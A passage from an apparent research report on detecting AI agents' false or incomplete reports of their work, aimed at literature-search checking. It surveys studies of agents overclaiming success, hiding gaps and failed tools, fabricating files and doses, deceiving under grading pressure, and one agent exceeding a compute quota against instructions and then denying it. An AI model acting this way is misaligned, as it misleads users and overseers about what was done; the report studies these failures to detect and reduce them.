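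Most of that reconciliation is counting, which a short program can do if the claims are structured. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes such a program. The agent writes its own file of steps, while separate software keeps independent logs of its tool calls, commands and file changes. After each session, a script compares the agent's file with the three logs. The agent's stated intentions and inferences remain self-reported.

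Ordinary prose is harder to check, and much of the evidence on checking it automatically comes from coding. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, the public collection of programming sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also studied. They started with 395 claims in agents' reports that a user had challenged and the agent had then corrected or admitted were wrong. They could identify the exact error in 339 of these, which they sorted into four categories. The last column below lists possible equivalents in literature search, which they did not study.

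| Category | Share of 339 claims | Example from coding | Possible equivalent in a search report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after sending the work to the wrong repository | "Comprehensive search", after three PubMed queries |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending tasks, when the directory listed 10 | 38 full texts instead of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An untested guess about why audio was silent, stated as fact | "Embase does not cover this topic", after a failed request |
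| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A successful health check of an older version, credited to the new one | A result from a preprint, credited to the published article |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. In the remaining 56 cases, about one in seven, the records did not show the state of the work clearly enough to classify the error, even though the agent had already admitted making one. Anyone checking real reports will therefore probably need the label "undecidable" fairly often.

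Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In the wrong-repository case, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it sent the result to a different repository from the one the user had asked for. A checker who compared "Done" with those events but not with the user's request would have labelled the claim supported. The 69.3% figure covers only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so it isn't the share of all reports that overstate success. Errors that users rarely notice may be of other kinds.

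To estimate how common false or unsupported claims are, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of sessions and examined 435 reports. They found at least one such claim in 162 (37.24%). Of those, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The true share could be higher because some claims remained unresolved and the researchers may have missed others.

They then built a detector, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the record of the work that preceded it, identifies the checkable claims, and compares them with the record, guided by the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims in the report. FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the plain request (95% confidence interval for the difference: 9.71 to 15.49 percentage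 points). Macro-F1 reflects both missed errors and false alarms, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims.

The practical difference is larger than those scores suggest. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published percentages imply that 484 of them were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of these and raised 42 false alarms. With the plain request, the model caught only 289 and raised 78 false alarms. An operator who asks a strong model to look for problems should expect it to miss about two in five unfaithful claims. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the categories, because FaithDetector's instructions also differed in other ways.

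In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a report's claim that a package installation command had created a particular file, because the agent had never confirmed that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim. According to the record, the file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. A literature checker could be too strict in the same way, for example by rejecting "We searched PubMed" because the log contains a successful PubMed query but no separate confirmation that PubMed ran it.

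The test's design limits how far its results apply to methods reports. FaithDetector uses only two labels, and "unfaithful" covers both claims that the record contradicts and claims that go further than it supports. The researchers also left unresolved claims out of the scoring. The score therefore does not show how well the detector would separate contradicted claims from undecidable ones, which is the distinction a log checker most needs to make.

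False alarms would also make up a larger share of all alarms if false claims were rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims in a set of search reports were false, and the detector performed as it did on code. It would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 21 other claims, so about a third of its alarms would be false. Literature search has an advantage here because many claims in a methods report are counts that rules can check without a model. It would make sense to use rules for those and a detector for the rest, and to have a person review each flagged claim before calling it an overclaim.

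A reviewer also needs to see why a claim received its label. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that links an agent's claims to the recorded work behind them. The system runs alongside a session without changing the agent, and the prototype works with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It first copies the session's messages, tool calls and results into an ordered set of records. A language model then groups the records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result. Files, tables and plots get their own entries. Links with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports" connect all of these. A reviewer can follow a claim's links back to the work and open the original records.

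Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed that the function should handle missing nodes, added code and a test for that, and reran the tests. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run. LEDGER's graph showed which run had tested which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the claim of success covered.

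The program that extracts the records follows fixed rules, but the model's groupings and links can be incomplete or wrong. Kim and colleagues call the graph "an audit aid rather than a source of truth" and keep the original records visible beside it. They did not measure how often the links are correct or whether reviewers find more errors when they use them, so two demonstrations are the only evidence so far that the system helps.

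A graph of a literature search could rely less on a model. In the invented run, the log records that event 19 was a query and that the address requested in event 23 was its fourth result. Only the final link, from the returned text to a sentence in the synthesis, requires interpretation. *Soei* (2026), a design for tracking the work of several coding agents, attaches to every inferred link a confidence level and the identifiers of the events that support it. If the search graph did the same, a checker could accept the recorded links and spend the available time on the inferred ones, starting with those of lowest confidence.

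## How often agents misreport their work, and why

The invented methods report listed 38 full texts, but the agent had opened only 14 sources. To find out whether such errors are common, researchers would need hundreds of real methods reports, each with its log. The largest studies so far cover coding and file-review agents, whose software already records every step. Smaller studies cover search agents and agents whose tools have failed. The misreporting rates in these studies range from 3% to over 90%, partly because researchers divide by different things, such as all runs, incomplete runs or claims of success.

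### Claims of a complete review

Smyth and colleagues devised their measure of touched files for OverclaimBench, a set of tests they published in September 2026. In its five scenarios, an agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews infrastructure settings (100 files), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vets a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files) or turns a software team's backlog into a work plan (519 documents). The agent then writes a one-page brief. The proofs and the backlog come closest to evidence synthesis, because the agent must read and condense many texts.

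In each scenario, the tools work, all the files are present, and the prompt puts no pressure on the agent. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review, so an agent that read half the files has an obvious place to say so. Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

The coverage test is lenient: a file counts as touched if the agent reached one of its unique lines, even through a search of the whole folder. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). More runs would have failed a stricter test, since only 19.3% of runs reached every unique line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

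A language model then sorted the 774 incomplete runs by what the agent had told the user. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of them, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs (the separate figures are rounded). The judging model was given the agent's final message as well as the brief, so the brief's one-page limit doesn't explain why agents left out the gap.

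| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: silent | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
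| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but was silent about two-thirds of the gaps in its work, while Claude Opus 5 was never silent about a gap. A checker who looked only for false statements would rank Grok far ahead of every other model, even though about three-quarters of Grok's incomplete reviews were misleading.

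A reader who has only the agent's report needs to know how often a claim of a full review is false. Agents made 409 false claims of a full review. Only 366 runs touched every file, so at most 366 claims were true and at least 53% were false.

To see whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a backup job that reports success while failing, and checked in every run whether the agent reported each one. Agents missed the defect in 58.2% of checks when they had falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4% when they had touched every file. The misses depended on what evidence the agents had received, not on the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had received all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects even more often, in 76.8% of checks, but their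 users knew that files remained to be checked.

Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only five scenarios and designed them mostly by trying them out on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They also made the collections large and scattered the evidence, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates therefore describe demanding reviews. The random sample of coding reports that Yang and colleagues examined may be a better guide to ordinary use. In that sample, 37% of reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

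The result applies less directly to literature search. "Every file" in a folder has a definite meaning because the folder has a fixed list of files, but nobody has a list of every relevant study. The closest equivalent is the reference list. A system's claim to have read every source it cites is the kind of claim that OverclaimBench tests.

### When subagents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times to test the effect of dividing the reading among subagents. They required subagents in half of these runs and prohibited them in the rest.

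| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched (average) | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read (average) | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues rightly emphasise that subagents did not make incomplete reviews more honest. But a user would also care that misleading reviews became less common overall, because more reviews were complete. The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% doesn't isolate the effect of delegation on honesty, because it compares the reviews that stayed incomplete despite subagents with a larger and probably different set.

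Claude Sonnet 5's results suggest that delegating work to subagents could reduce disclosure. With or without subagents, the model explicitly claimed a full review in about 60% of its incomplete runs. Without subagents, it disclosed the gap in all the others. With subagents, it neither explicitly claimed a full review nor disclosed the gap in about a quarter of its incomplete runs. This could happen because a lead agent that receives only summaries may lack information about which files its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card (a document that a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

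### What a short report leaves out

OverclaimBench tests one kind of statement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich instead asked how much of an agent's work appears in its report at all. They translated three texts from each of their 5,851 coding sessions into sequences of action types, such as reading a file, writing one or running a command. The log (L) gives the actions the agent took, the plan (P) gives those it announced, and the report (R) gives those it claimed afterwards. The main measures are:

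```
omission       = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches) / (all logged actions)

recoverability = 2k / (r + n)
                 r = actions that a reader infers from the report alone
                 n = actions in the log
                 k = actions that agree in type between the two

repair         = LCS(R, P) / |R|  −  LCS(R, L) / |R|
```

Recoverability is the standard F1 score. The "reader" was a language model. |R| is the number of actions in the report. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Repair is positive when the report is more similar to the plan than to what the agent did.

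Mean omission was 0.906 and mean recoverability was 0.202, but both figures depend heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions has an omission of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, even if every claim is true and important. Short reports also limit recoverability. A reader who infers four actions from such a report, all correctly, scores 8/63, or 0.13. The median in the study was 0.14.

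A short report can still be honest. The corrected methods report in the invented example accounts for every query and page request, but it makes about ten claims about a log of 26 events, so its omission would be at least 0.62. "We requested 17 pages" is one claim that covers 17 events. Recoverability is a better measure here, since a reader could infer 17 page requests from that sentence. For a literature search, the useful test is whether the report leaves out something that would change a reader's judgement, such as a database that returned an error. Neither omission nor recoverability measures this. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

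Repair measures a report's accuracy more than its length. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. The whole report matches the plan, but only two-thirds of it matches the log, so repair, the difference, is 0.33. Median repair was zero across the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. Repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), which is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in order, or 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|. In the most divergent sessions, most reports resembled the plan more than the log.

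Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and repair can't be positive. In general, repair can't exceed the divergence multiplied by |P|/|R|, so sessions with more divergence have more room for a high repair score. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences. This barely changed the result, but it doesn't remove the ceiling. Repeating the analysis with reports shuffled between sessions would show how much of the correlation is not produced by the definitions.

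The idea is still worth testing on search agents because it would explain an error like the one in the invented report. A model that planned to search PubMed, Embase and Scopus but searched only PubMed might write its methods section from the plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but they acknowledge that the attempt failed. They used a language model to judge the harder claims and compared its judgments with those of a person reading the same logs. The model judged 66 of 99 claims supported, and the person judged 36 supported. They agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with the 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.185. In 37 of the disagreements, only the model judged the claim supported, and in the other 7, only the person did. The overall estimate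 that 35.3% of claims were unsupported is therefore probably too low, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from it.

### Search agents that stop too early

To study search agents, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three independent conditions, as they report in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*. Choosing studies for a review is similar, since each study might have to be randomised, involve adults and follow them for at least six months.

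After every step, a language model recorded whether the search results satisfied each condition for each candidate answer, refuted it or left it unknown. It also recorded whether the agent had affirmed, denied or not addressed the condition in its reasoning trace. Ko and colleagues call a final answer "underverified" if the evidence leaves one or more conditions unestablished. People who checked a sample of these judgements found 93% of them correct.

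Among the agents tested without extra help, between 52% and 95% of answers were underverified. Tongyi-DeepResearch did best, with 56.7% of its answers correct and 52.1% underverified. These categories overlap because 19.1% of its answers were both. In those cases, the missing fact may have come from the model's training or a correct guess. This hardly matters for a quiz, but a review whose methods section claims that every included study met the criteria needs evidence for each criterion.

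Ko and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens, and a single run can show more than one:

- *Bare assertion:* the agent affirms a condition for which it has found no evidence.
- *Overlooked refutation:* the search results contradict a condition, but the agent does not reject the candidate.
- *Stagnation:* the agent's last few searches add nothing, and it answers with a condition still open.
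- *Premature exit:* the agent answers without ever addressing a condition.

A larger model made some of these errors less often but others more often. When Ko and colleagues replaced the 20-billion-parameter model in an agent called Search-o1 with a 120-billion-parameter one, premature exits fell from 61% to 47%, but bare assertions rose from 20% to 27%. This shift is a problem for readers of methods reports, because an agent that affirms every criterion sounds more thorough than one that skips some.

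An agent's statement that it has searched enough is also weak evidence that it has. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents and found that both successful and unsuccessful ones often made this statement, although the successful ones had searched more widely. In its harder test, GPT-5.6-sol bought the wrong product in 50 runs, and in all 50 it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. *DoGBench* (2026) cites two studies with similar findings. In one, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In the other, models sometimes stopped based on how many turns they had taken instead of checking for a decisive fact.

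Hitting a limit is seldom why agents leave work unfinished. *BABA-Bench* (2026) has agents handle long cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent chose to stop, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs with required outcomes missing. Agents most often fell short because they failed to find the route to the outcome, so some of those false claims may have been honest mistakes. An agent reviewing a folder can list the files it hasn't opened, but an agent handling a patient's case may not know that a step exists, and an agent searching the literature may similarly not know that a relevant study exists.

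### Failed tools and missing files

Search systems often run into dead links and unreadable files. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such failures, giving 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not properly complete, and checked whether the final answer disclosed the problem. They call the failure to disclose "upward deception", after the way employees hide bad news from superiors. The term applies whenever the report makes a task look successful but the record shows otherwise, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

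| Situation | What counted as deception | Average over 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | Answering without reporting this | 76.4% |
| The requested file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Answering from the other file without reporting the failure | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% |
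| The file does not exist online | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% |

Each situation has a counterpart in literature search. An article may fail to open, an abstract may lack a number needed for the synthesis, a preprint may be available when the published version isn't, and a reference may not exist. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, the agent could not find a dose for the anticoagulant Xarelto in its file, but it gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the requested file did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of runs. That rate excludes fakes that carried any hint that they were synthetic.

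The wording of the task made a large difference. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the most deceptive models, the share of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut deception from 64–83% to 25–50%. If a form requires the number of full texts read, an agent may therefore invent one. A safer form would accept "unknown" and include a separate question about failures.

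These were models from 2025, but false reports of success also turn up in tests without sabotage. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. The agent claimed a success that had not happened in 45–48% of failed airline and retail cases, but in only 3% of failed telecom cases. In the telecom cases, the customer could also act on the system and would perhaps notice that nothing had changed. A user who receives a literature synthesis usually can't see such a failure, so the airline and retail cases are the closer comparison.

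### Why agents misreport

Forgetting is the most innocent explanation for misreporting, since early pages can drop out of the model's input. It can't explain much of the false reporting in OverclaimBench, because each collection fits in the context window of every proprietary model tested. The billing-service files come to about 17,000 tokens, less than 4% of the smallest window. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models under pressure and found that longer runs did not consistently involve more deception. Forgetting probably matters more in literature search, where the texts are much longer.

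Agents may also make ordinary mistakes in summarising. A model writing about its own work is producing plausible text about a familiar kind of task, and it may fill gaps with what usually happens. The best example is the proof-review scenario, in which Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step correctly, without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification and that it had checked the proof line by line, although the faulty step had no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised the argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof. A model could misdescribe a well-known study in the same way.

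If all misreporting were of this kind, agents would sometimes claim less work than they had done. The main studies cannot show whether they do. OverclaimBench counts a run as complete if it touched every file, whatever the agent reported, and Yang and colleagues took their examples of false claims from cases where a user had objected. The evidence is lopsided partly because of what researchers looked for.

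Experiments with pressure give better evidence that misreporting involves more than clumsy summarising. *DecepEval* (2026) runs the same task with and without an inducement to mislead, and agents deceived more often with the inducement. In one case, an agent had not delivered the required code. Under a neutral prompt, it reported this truthfully. It reported deceptively when the prompt urged it to report progress and warned that its evaluation would penalise an honest report. The agent could evidently write an accurate report, but the expected reward changed what it wrote.

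Training could create the same incentive without any such prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The whole run often gets a single score. If the grader sees only the final report, or looks at the log carelessly, a confident claim of complete work may score higher than an admission that 40 files remain. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts this account in general terms, writing that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because attempts that look successful earn a high reward. Smyth and colleagues consider the explanation plausible but did not test it.

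They also describe a related possibility, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose the training tasks are short enough that the model always does the work it reports. "Do the work" and "report that the work is done" then earn the same rewards, and the model may learn either. The difference shows only later, when a task is long enough that doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. Better graders would fix the first problem but not this one. To fix this one, developers would need to include training tasks that the model is likely to leave unfinished, and reward it for reporting that accurately.

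Guo and colleagues add that tools often signal failure weakly. An error message may be one line among thousands, with no instruction on how to respond, and the model carries on as if the step had worked. Operators can fix this themselves, for example by having the software insert a list of failed requests before the model writes its report. Ko and colleagues built a tracker on this principle, in which a second model gives the agent a list of conditions that still lack evidence after each step. With the 120-billion-parameter model, underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8% and correct answers rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the agent to keep searching reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but took about 27 more turns and raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. The tracker made almost no difference to underverification for Tongyi-DeepResearch.

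Different errors probably have different causes. Rewards for apparent success are the most likely cause of explicit false claims, since both inducements and changes in training affect how often models make them. Lead agents that rely on subagents leave some things out because they lack the information. Loose summarising is enough to explain an error like 212 "screened" records, which attaches the wrong word to a real number.

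### Training agents to admit failure

The problem became widely known with OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025. Smyth and colleagues recount that Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, investigated a pre-release version and found that it claimed actions it had never taken. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes a related case from outside tests by Apollo Research. The agent raised its computing quota from 100 to 500 credits against instructions, then told an administrator that it had kept to the limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the model towards a goal, so this case is less informative about ordinary use.

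For its next main reasoning model, GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were far too large. In others, the browsing tool was switched off or returned errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't there. OpenAI then compared how often the two models gave deceptive answers:

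| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, and the browsing test is directly relevant to literature search. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways, so the new training may not have caused all of the change. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks.

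Guo and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5 learned to report failures reliably only in some situations. When the requested file did not exist online, GPT-5 reported the failure every time. When the file existed but there was no tool for downloading it, GPT-5 failed to report this in 72.5% of runs, although it rarely passed off an invented file as real. When the file-reading tool was broken, it answered without disclosing the failure in 62.5% of runs.

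OverclaimBench tests agents on work that is possible but tedious, which is further from that training. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI introduced the training on impossible tasks. They still explicitly claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%, the worst record of the major providers. A model can apparently learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early. In a literature search, stopping early is likely to be the more common failure, since the agent can open most articles but reads too few of them.

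AI companies now test their own models for misreporting. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the deception tests from the GPT-5 card and adds tests for two behaviours seen in an earlier model, including using a calculator tool to avoid citations. According to Smyth and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding, and Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion. A low score on such a test is reassuring about the situations it covers but may reveal little about others, as shown by the gap between GPT-5's results with broken tools and GPT-5.6's results on long reviews. Operators would learn more by running the system on 50 of their own search questions and checking the methods reports against the logs.

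OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method of training models to report, separately from their answers, when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. After a literature search, such a confession might list three sources that the model cited from their snippets alone. A checker would still have to compare the confession with the retrieval log.

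## Dropped sources, empty searches and conclusions with no source

A checker can use a complete log to verify most of the counts in a methods report. The log is less useful for checking the reason a system gives for leaving out a study, a statement that a search found nothing, or a conclusion that appears in none of the retrieved pages. The checker can still use it to rule out some explanations, and could rule out more if the system kept better records during the search.

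### Why the system left a source out

In the invented run, the search results contained 131 distinct records, and the synthesis cited 12 of them. The system had opened only 5 of the other 119. Suppose the methods report adds that the system excluded trials with fewer than 30 participants, and one of those 5 sources is a trial with 18. The reason fits, but at least three histories are possible:

- *A rule applied at the time.* The system set the limit before it searched, noticed the 18 participants when it opened the trial, and rejected it.
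- *A reason invented afterwards.* The system passed over the trial for some other reason, perhaps because the result didn't fit its draft, and came up with the sample size when it wrote the report.
- *A source never considered.* The page arrived, the model went on to its next query, and it never assessed the trial at all. The general sentence about small trials just happens to cover it.

All three leave the same retrieval log, with one successful page request for a trial that the synthesis doesn't cite.

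The checker can at least test whether the stated reason is possible. If the returned text ended before the number of participants, and the number wasn't in any snippet either, the model had no basis for the reason. If the synthesis cites another trial with 20 participants, the system did not apply the rule as stated. A reason that passes both tests is plausible, but the checker doesn't know whether it caused the exclusion.

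The first test will often matter, because many systems open few pages. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how many of the links cited by five systems had been opened by the system citing them. Two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, opened 9% to 30%, depending on the model and question set. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5%. There is little reason to think such systems read rejected pages more carefully than cited ones, so a detailed criticism of a rejected study's methods deserves suspicion.

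Language models can invent reasons of this kind. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that led it to leave out an item it would normally include, then asked it why the item was missing. Because they had planted the cause, they could tell a true explanation from an invented one. In one example, the model named Einstein in about 99% of ordinary runs when answering a question about the 20th century. After the hint, it left him out and said he had done most of his work before the 20th century. That is false, but an invented reason for excluding a medical trial could be accurate about the trial, and a checker would have no way to catch it.

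*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the general argument that a model can write a sensible rationale without being able to identify what produced the decision. Such rationales are still useful for suggesting hypotheses or summarising a pattern. In a search, the real cause of a decision may be something no methods report would mention. Sharma and Suchdev cite the DeepHalluBench benchmark, in which agents favoured evidence that they met early or repeatedly. An agent could leave out a study just because it appeared only once, in the last set of results.

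### Relevant papers that agents found and dropped

Dropping sources would matter less if agents dropped only irrelevant ones. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search agents could find the papers that matter to a research project. Lead authors from 207 recent computer science papers reviewed 894 questions describing what they had wanted to know at the start of their projects. For each question, they labelled earlier papers that had helped the project or could have helped it. The agents then had to find those papers in a collection of about 191,000 and rank them, using only titles and abstracts.

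Two of the agents used the same search engine as a tool. Its top 100 results for the original question included 70% of the papers the authors had credited. Of these, an agent built on GPT-4.1 kept 57% in its own top 20, and a "deep research" agent built on o3 kept 48%.

The percentages refer to the search engine's top 100, which included papers the agents hadn't seen, so they don't show that the agents threw away about half of what they found. About half of the credited papers never appeared in any search that an agent ran. Together, the published figures suggest that the GPT-4.1 agent dropped very roughly one in eight of the credited papers it had seen, and the o3 agent about one in three. More of the loss therefore came from papers that the agents never saw and so couldn't have given a reason for excluding.

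Agents still lost some papers after retrieving them. For one question about chain-of-thought (a model's step-by-step written reasoning), the o3 agent's first search returned two credited papers, ranked first and fifth. Its second search returned one of them again, ranked second. The agent made 22 calls and included neither paper in its final ranking. The GPT-4.1 agent also retrieved both papers and kept one. A log of these runs would show when each paper appeared, but not whether the agent judged it irrelevant, preferred 20 others or lost track of it.

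Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 explain why credited papers in the agent's top 20 might help with the question. In 76% of the 219 cases they could compare, the explanation described the same connection as the author's. The true figure is probably lower, because GPT-4.1 also judged whether the explanations matched. They note that this shows only that the model can explain a paper's relevance when asked, not that this understanding is why the agent ranked the paper highly. Likewise, a model's stated reason for excluding a paper doesn't show that the paper was excluded for that reason.

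These results transfer fairly well to evidence synthesis because the task was literature search, but a paper that might inspire a project is harder to recognise than a trial that meets stated criteria. GPT-4.1 and o3 are also old models. The researchers chose them because the models' training ended before any of the 207 papers appeared. Agents built on Claude Fable 5.1, which may have seen the papers in training, did better but still left about half of the credited papers out of their top 20.

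Readers will rarely be told about sources dropped in this way. In a small comparison of commercial tools that write literature surveys, *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) reported that Google's tool often did not mention many of the sources it had collected.

### Recording each decision as the system makes it

The remedy is to have the system record a decision and a reason for each source when it decides, before it writes the synthesis. For the trial with 18 participants, the entry might look like this:

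```
run:        0412
position:   after event 15, before event 16      [recorder]
time:       2026-11-12 14:05:10 UTC              [recorder]
source:     text saved as 0412-15                [recorder]
decision:   exclude                              [model]
rule:       R3, at least 30 participants         [model]
passage:    "18 patients completed the trial"    [model]
```

The model writes the last three lines, so the entry is not independent evidence of why the system rejected the trial. The model could have rejected it because of its result and then cited the sample size. But the recorder writes the entry's position and time, so an entry between events 15 and 16 shows that the model did not invent the reason while writing its methods report. The record would also show if all the entries had been written together after the last event.

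The checker can also search the saved text for the quoted passage and compare the rule with the criteria that the system had before its first query. A short program can compare the decisions with the reference list and flag any source that the system rejected but cited, or accepted but left out. It would have flagged both ScholarCatalyst papers that the o3 agent lost if the agent had first marked them as relevant.

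Missing entries are informative too. If the system had recorded decisions only for the 14 sources it opened, the methods report would also need to disclose that another 117 records appeared in search results, and that the system cited 3 of them and recorded no decision on the other 114. It would be inaccurate to call those 114 "excluded", so the form for recording decisions should accept "not assessed" as an answer.

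An exclusion rule works best when it is set in advance. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for screening studies, every category of excluded work must apply either an already confirmed exclusion criterion or the review's stated focus. Categories can have exceptions, such as keeping a review article that also reports results from its own study. A decision that names such a rule is much easier to check than one that calls a paper "not sufficiently relevant".

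A model's stated reasons can help reviewers even when nobody knows whether those reasons caused its decision. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a review of time pressure in software development in which both human reviewers had missed a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team. Two language models marked the study for inclusion, and the humans changed their decision after reading one model's rationale, which referred to something in the abstract that they could check.

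Clarity is a poor guide to whether a reason is true, though. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a system that attaches a short reason to each highlighted passage. Three expert reviewers who tested it rated 95% of the explanations for excluded passages clear or highly clear, but an invented reason could earn the same rating.

Asking for reasons may also change the decisions. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. Screening trials against fixed criteria is a very different task and leaves less room for a model's decisions to change. An operator who adds decision entries should still run some old questions with and without them and compare which studies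 the system includes. If the lists differ, a person should check the studies that appear on only one list, since asking for reasons might have improved the selection.

### When a search finds nothing

A methods report may state that the system found no trials in children. A reader is likely to take this to mean that there are none, and may plan a new trial or withhold a treatment as a result. The log can confirm that a query returned an empty list. For the list to say anything about the literature, several other things must hold:

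| What must hold | How it can fail | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The query is valid | The tool accepts a malformed filter, which matches nothing | The raw query, and a test search with the same filters |
| The tool works | A fault produces an empty list instead of an error | The error field, and whether similar queries returned results |
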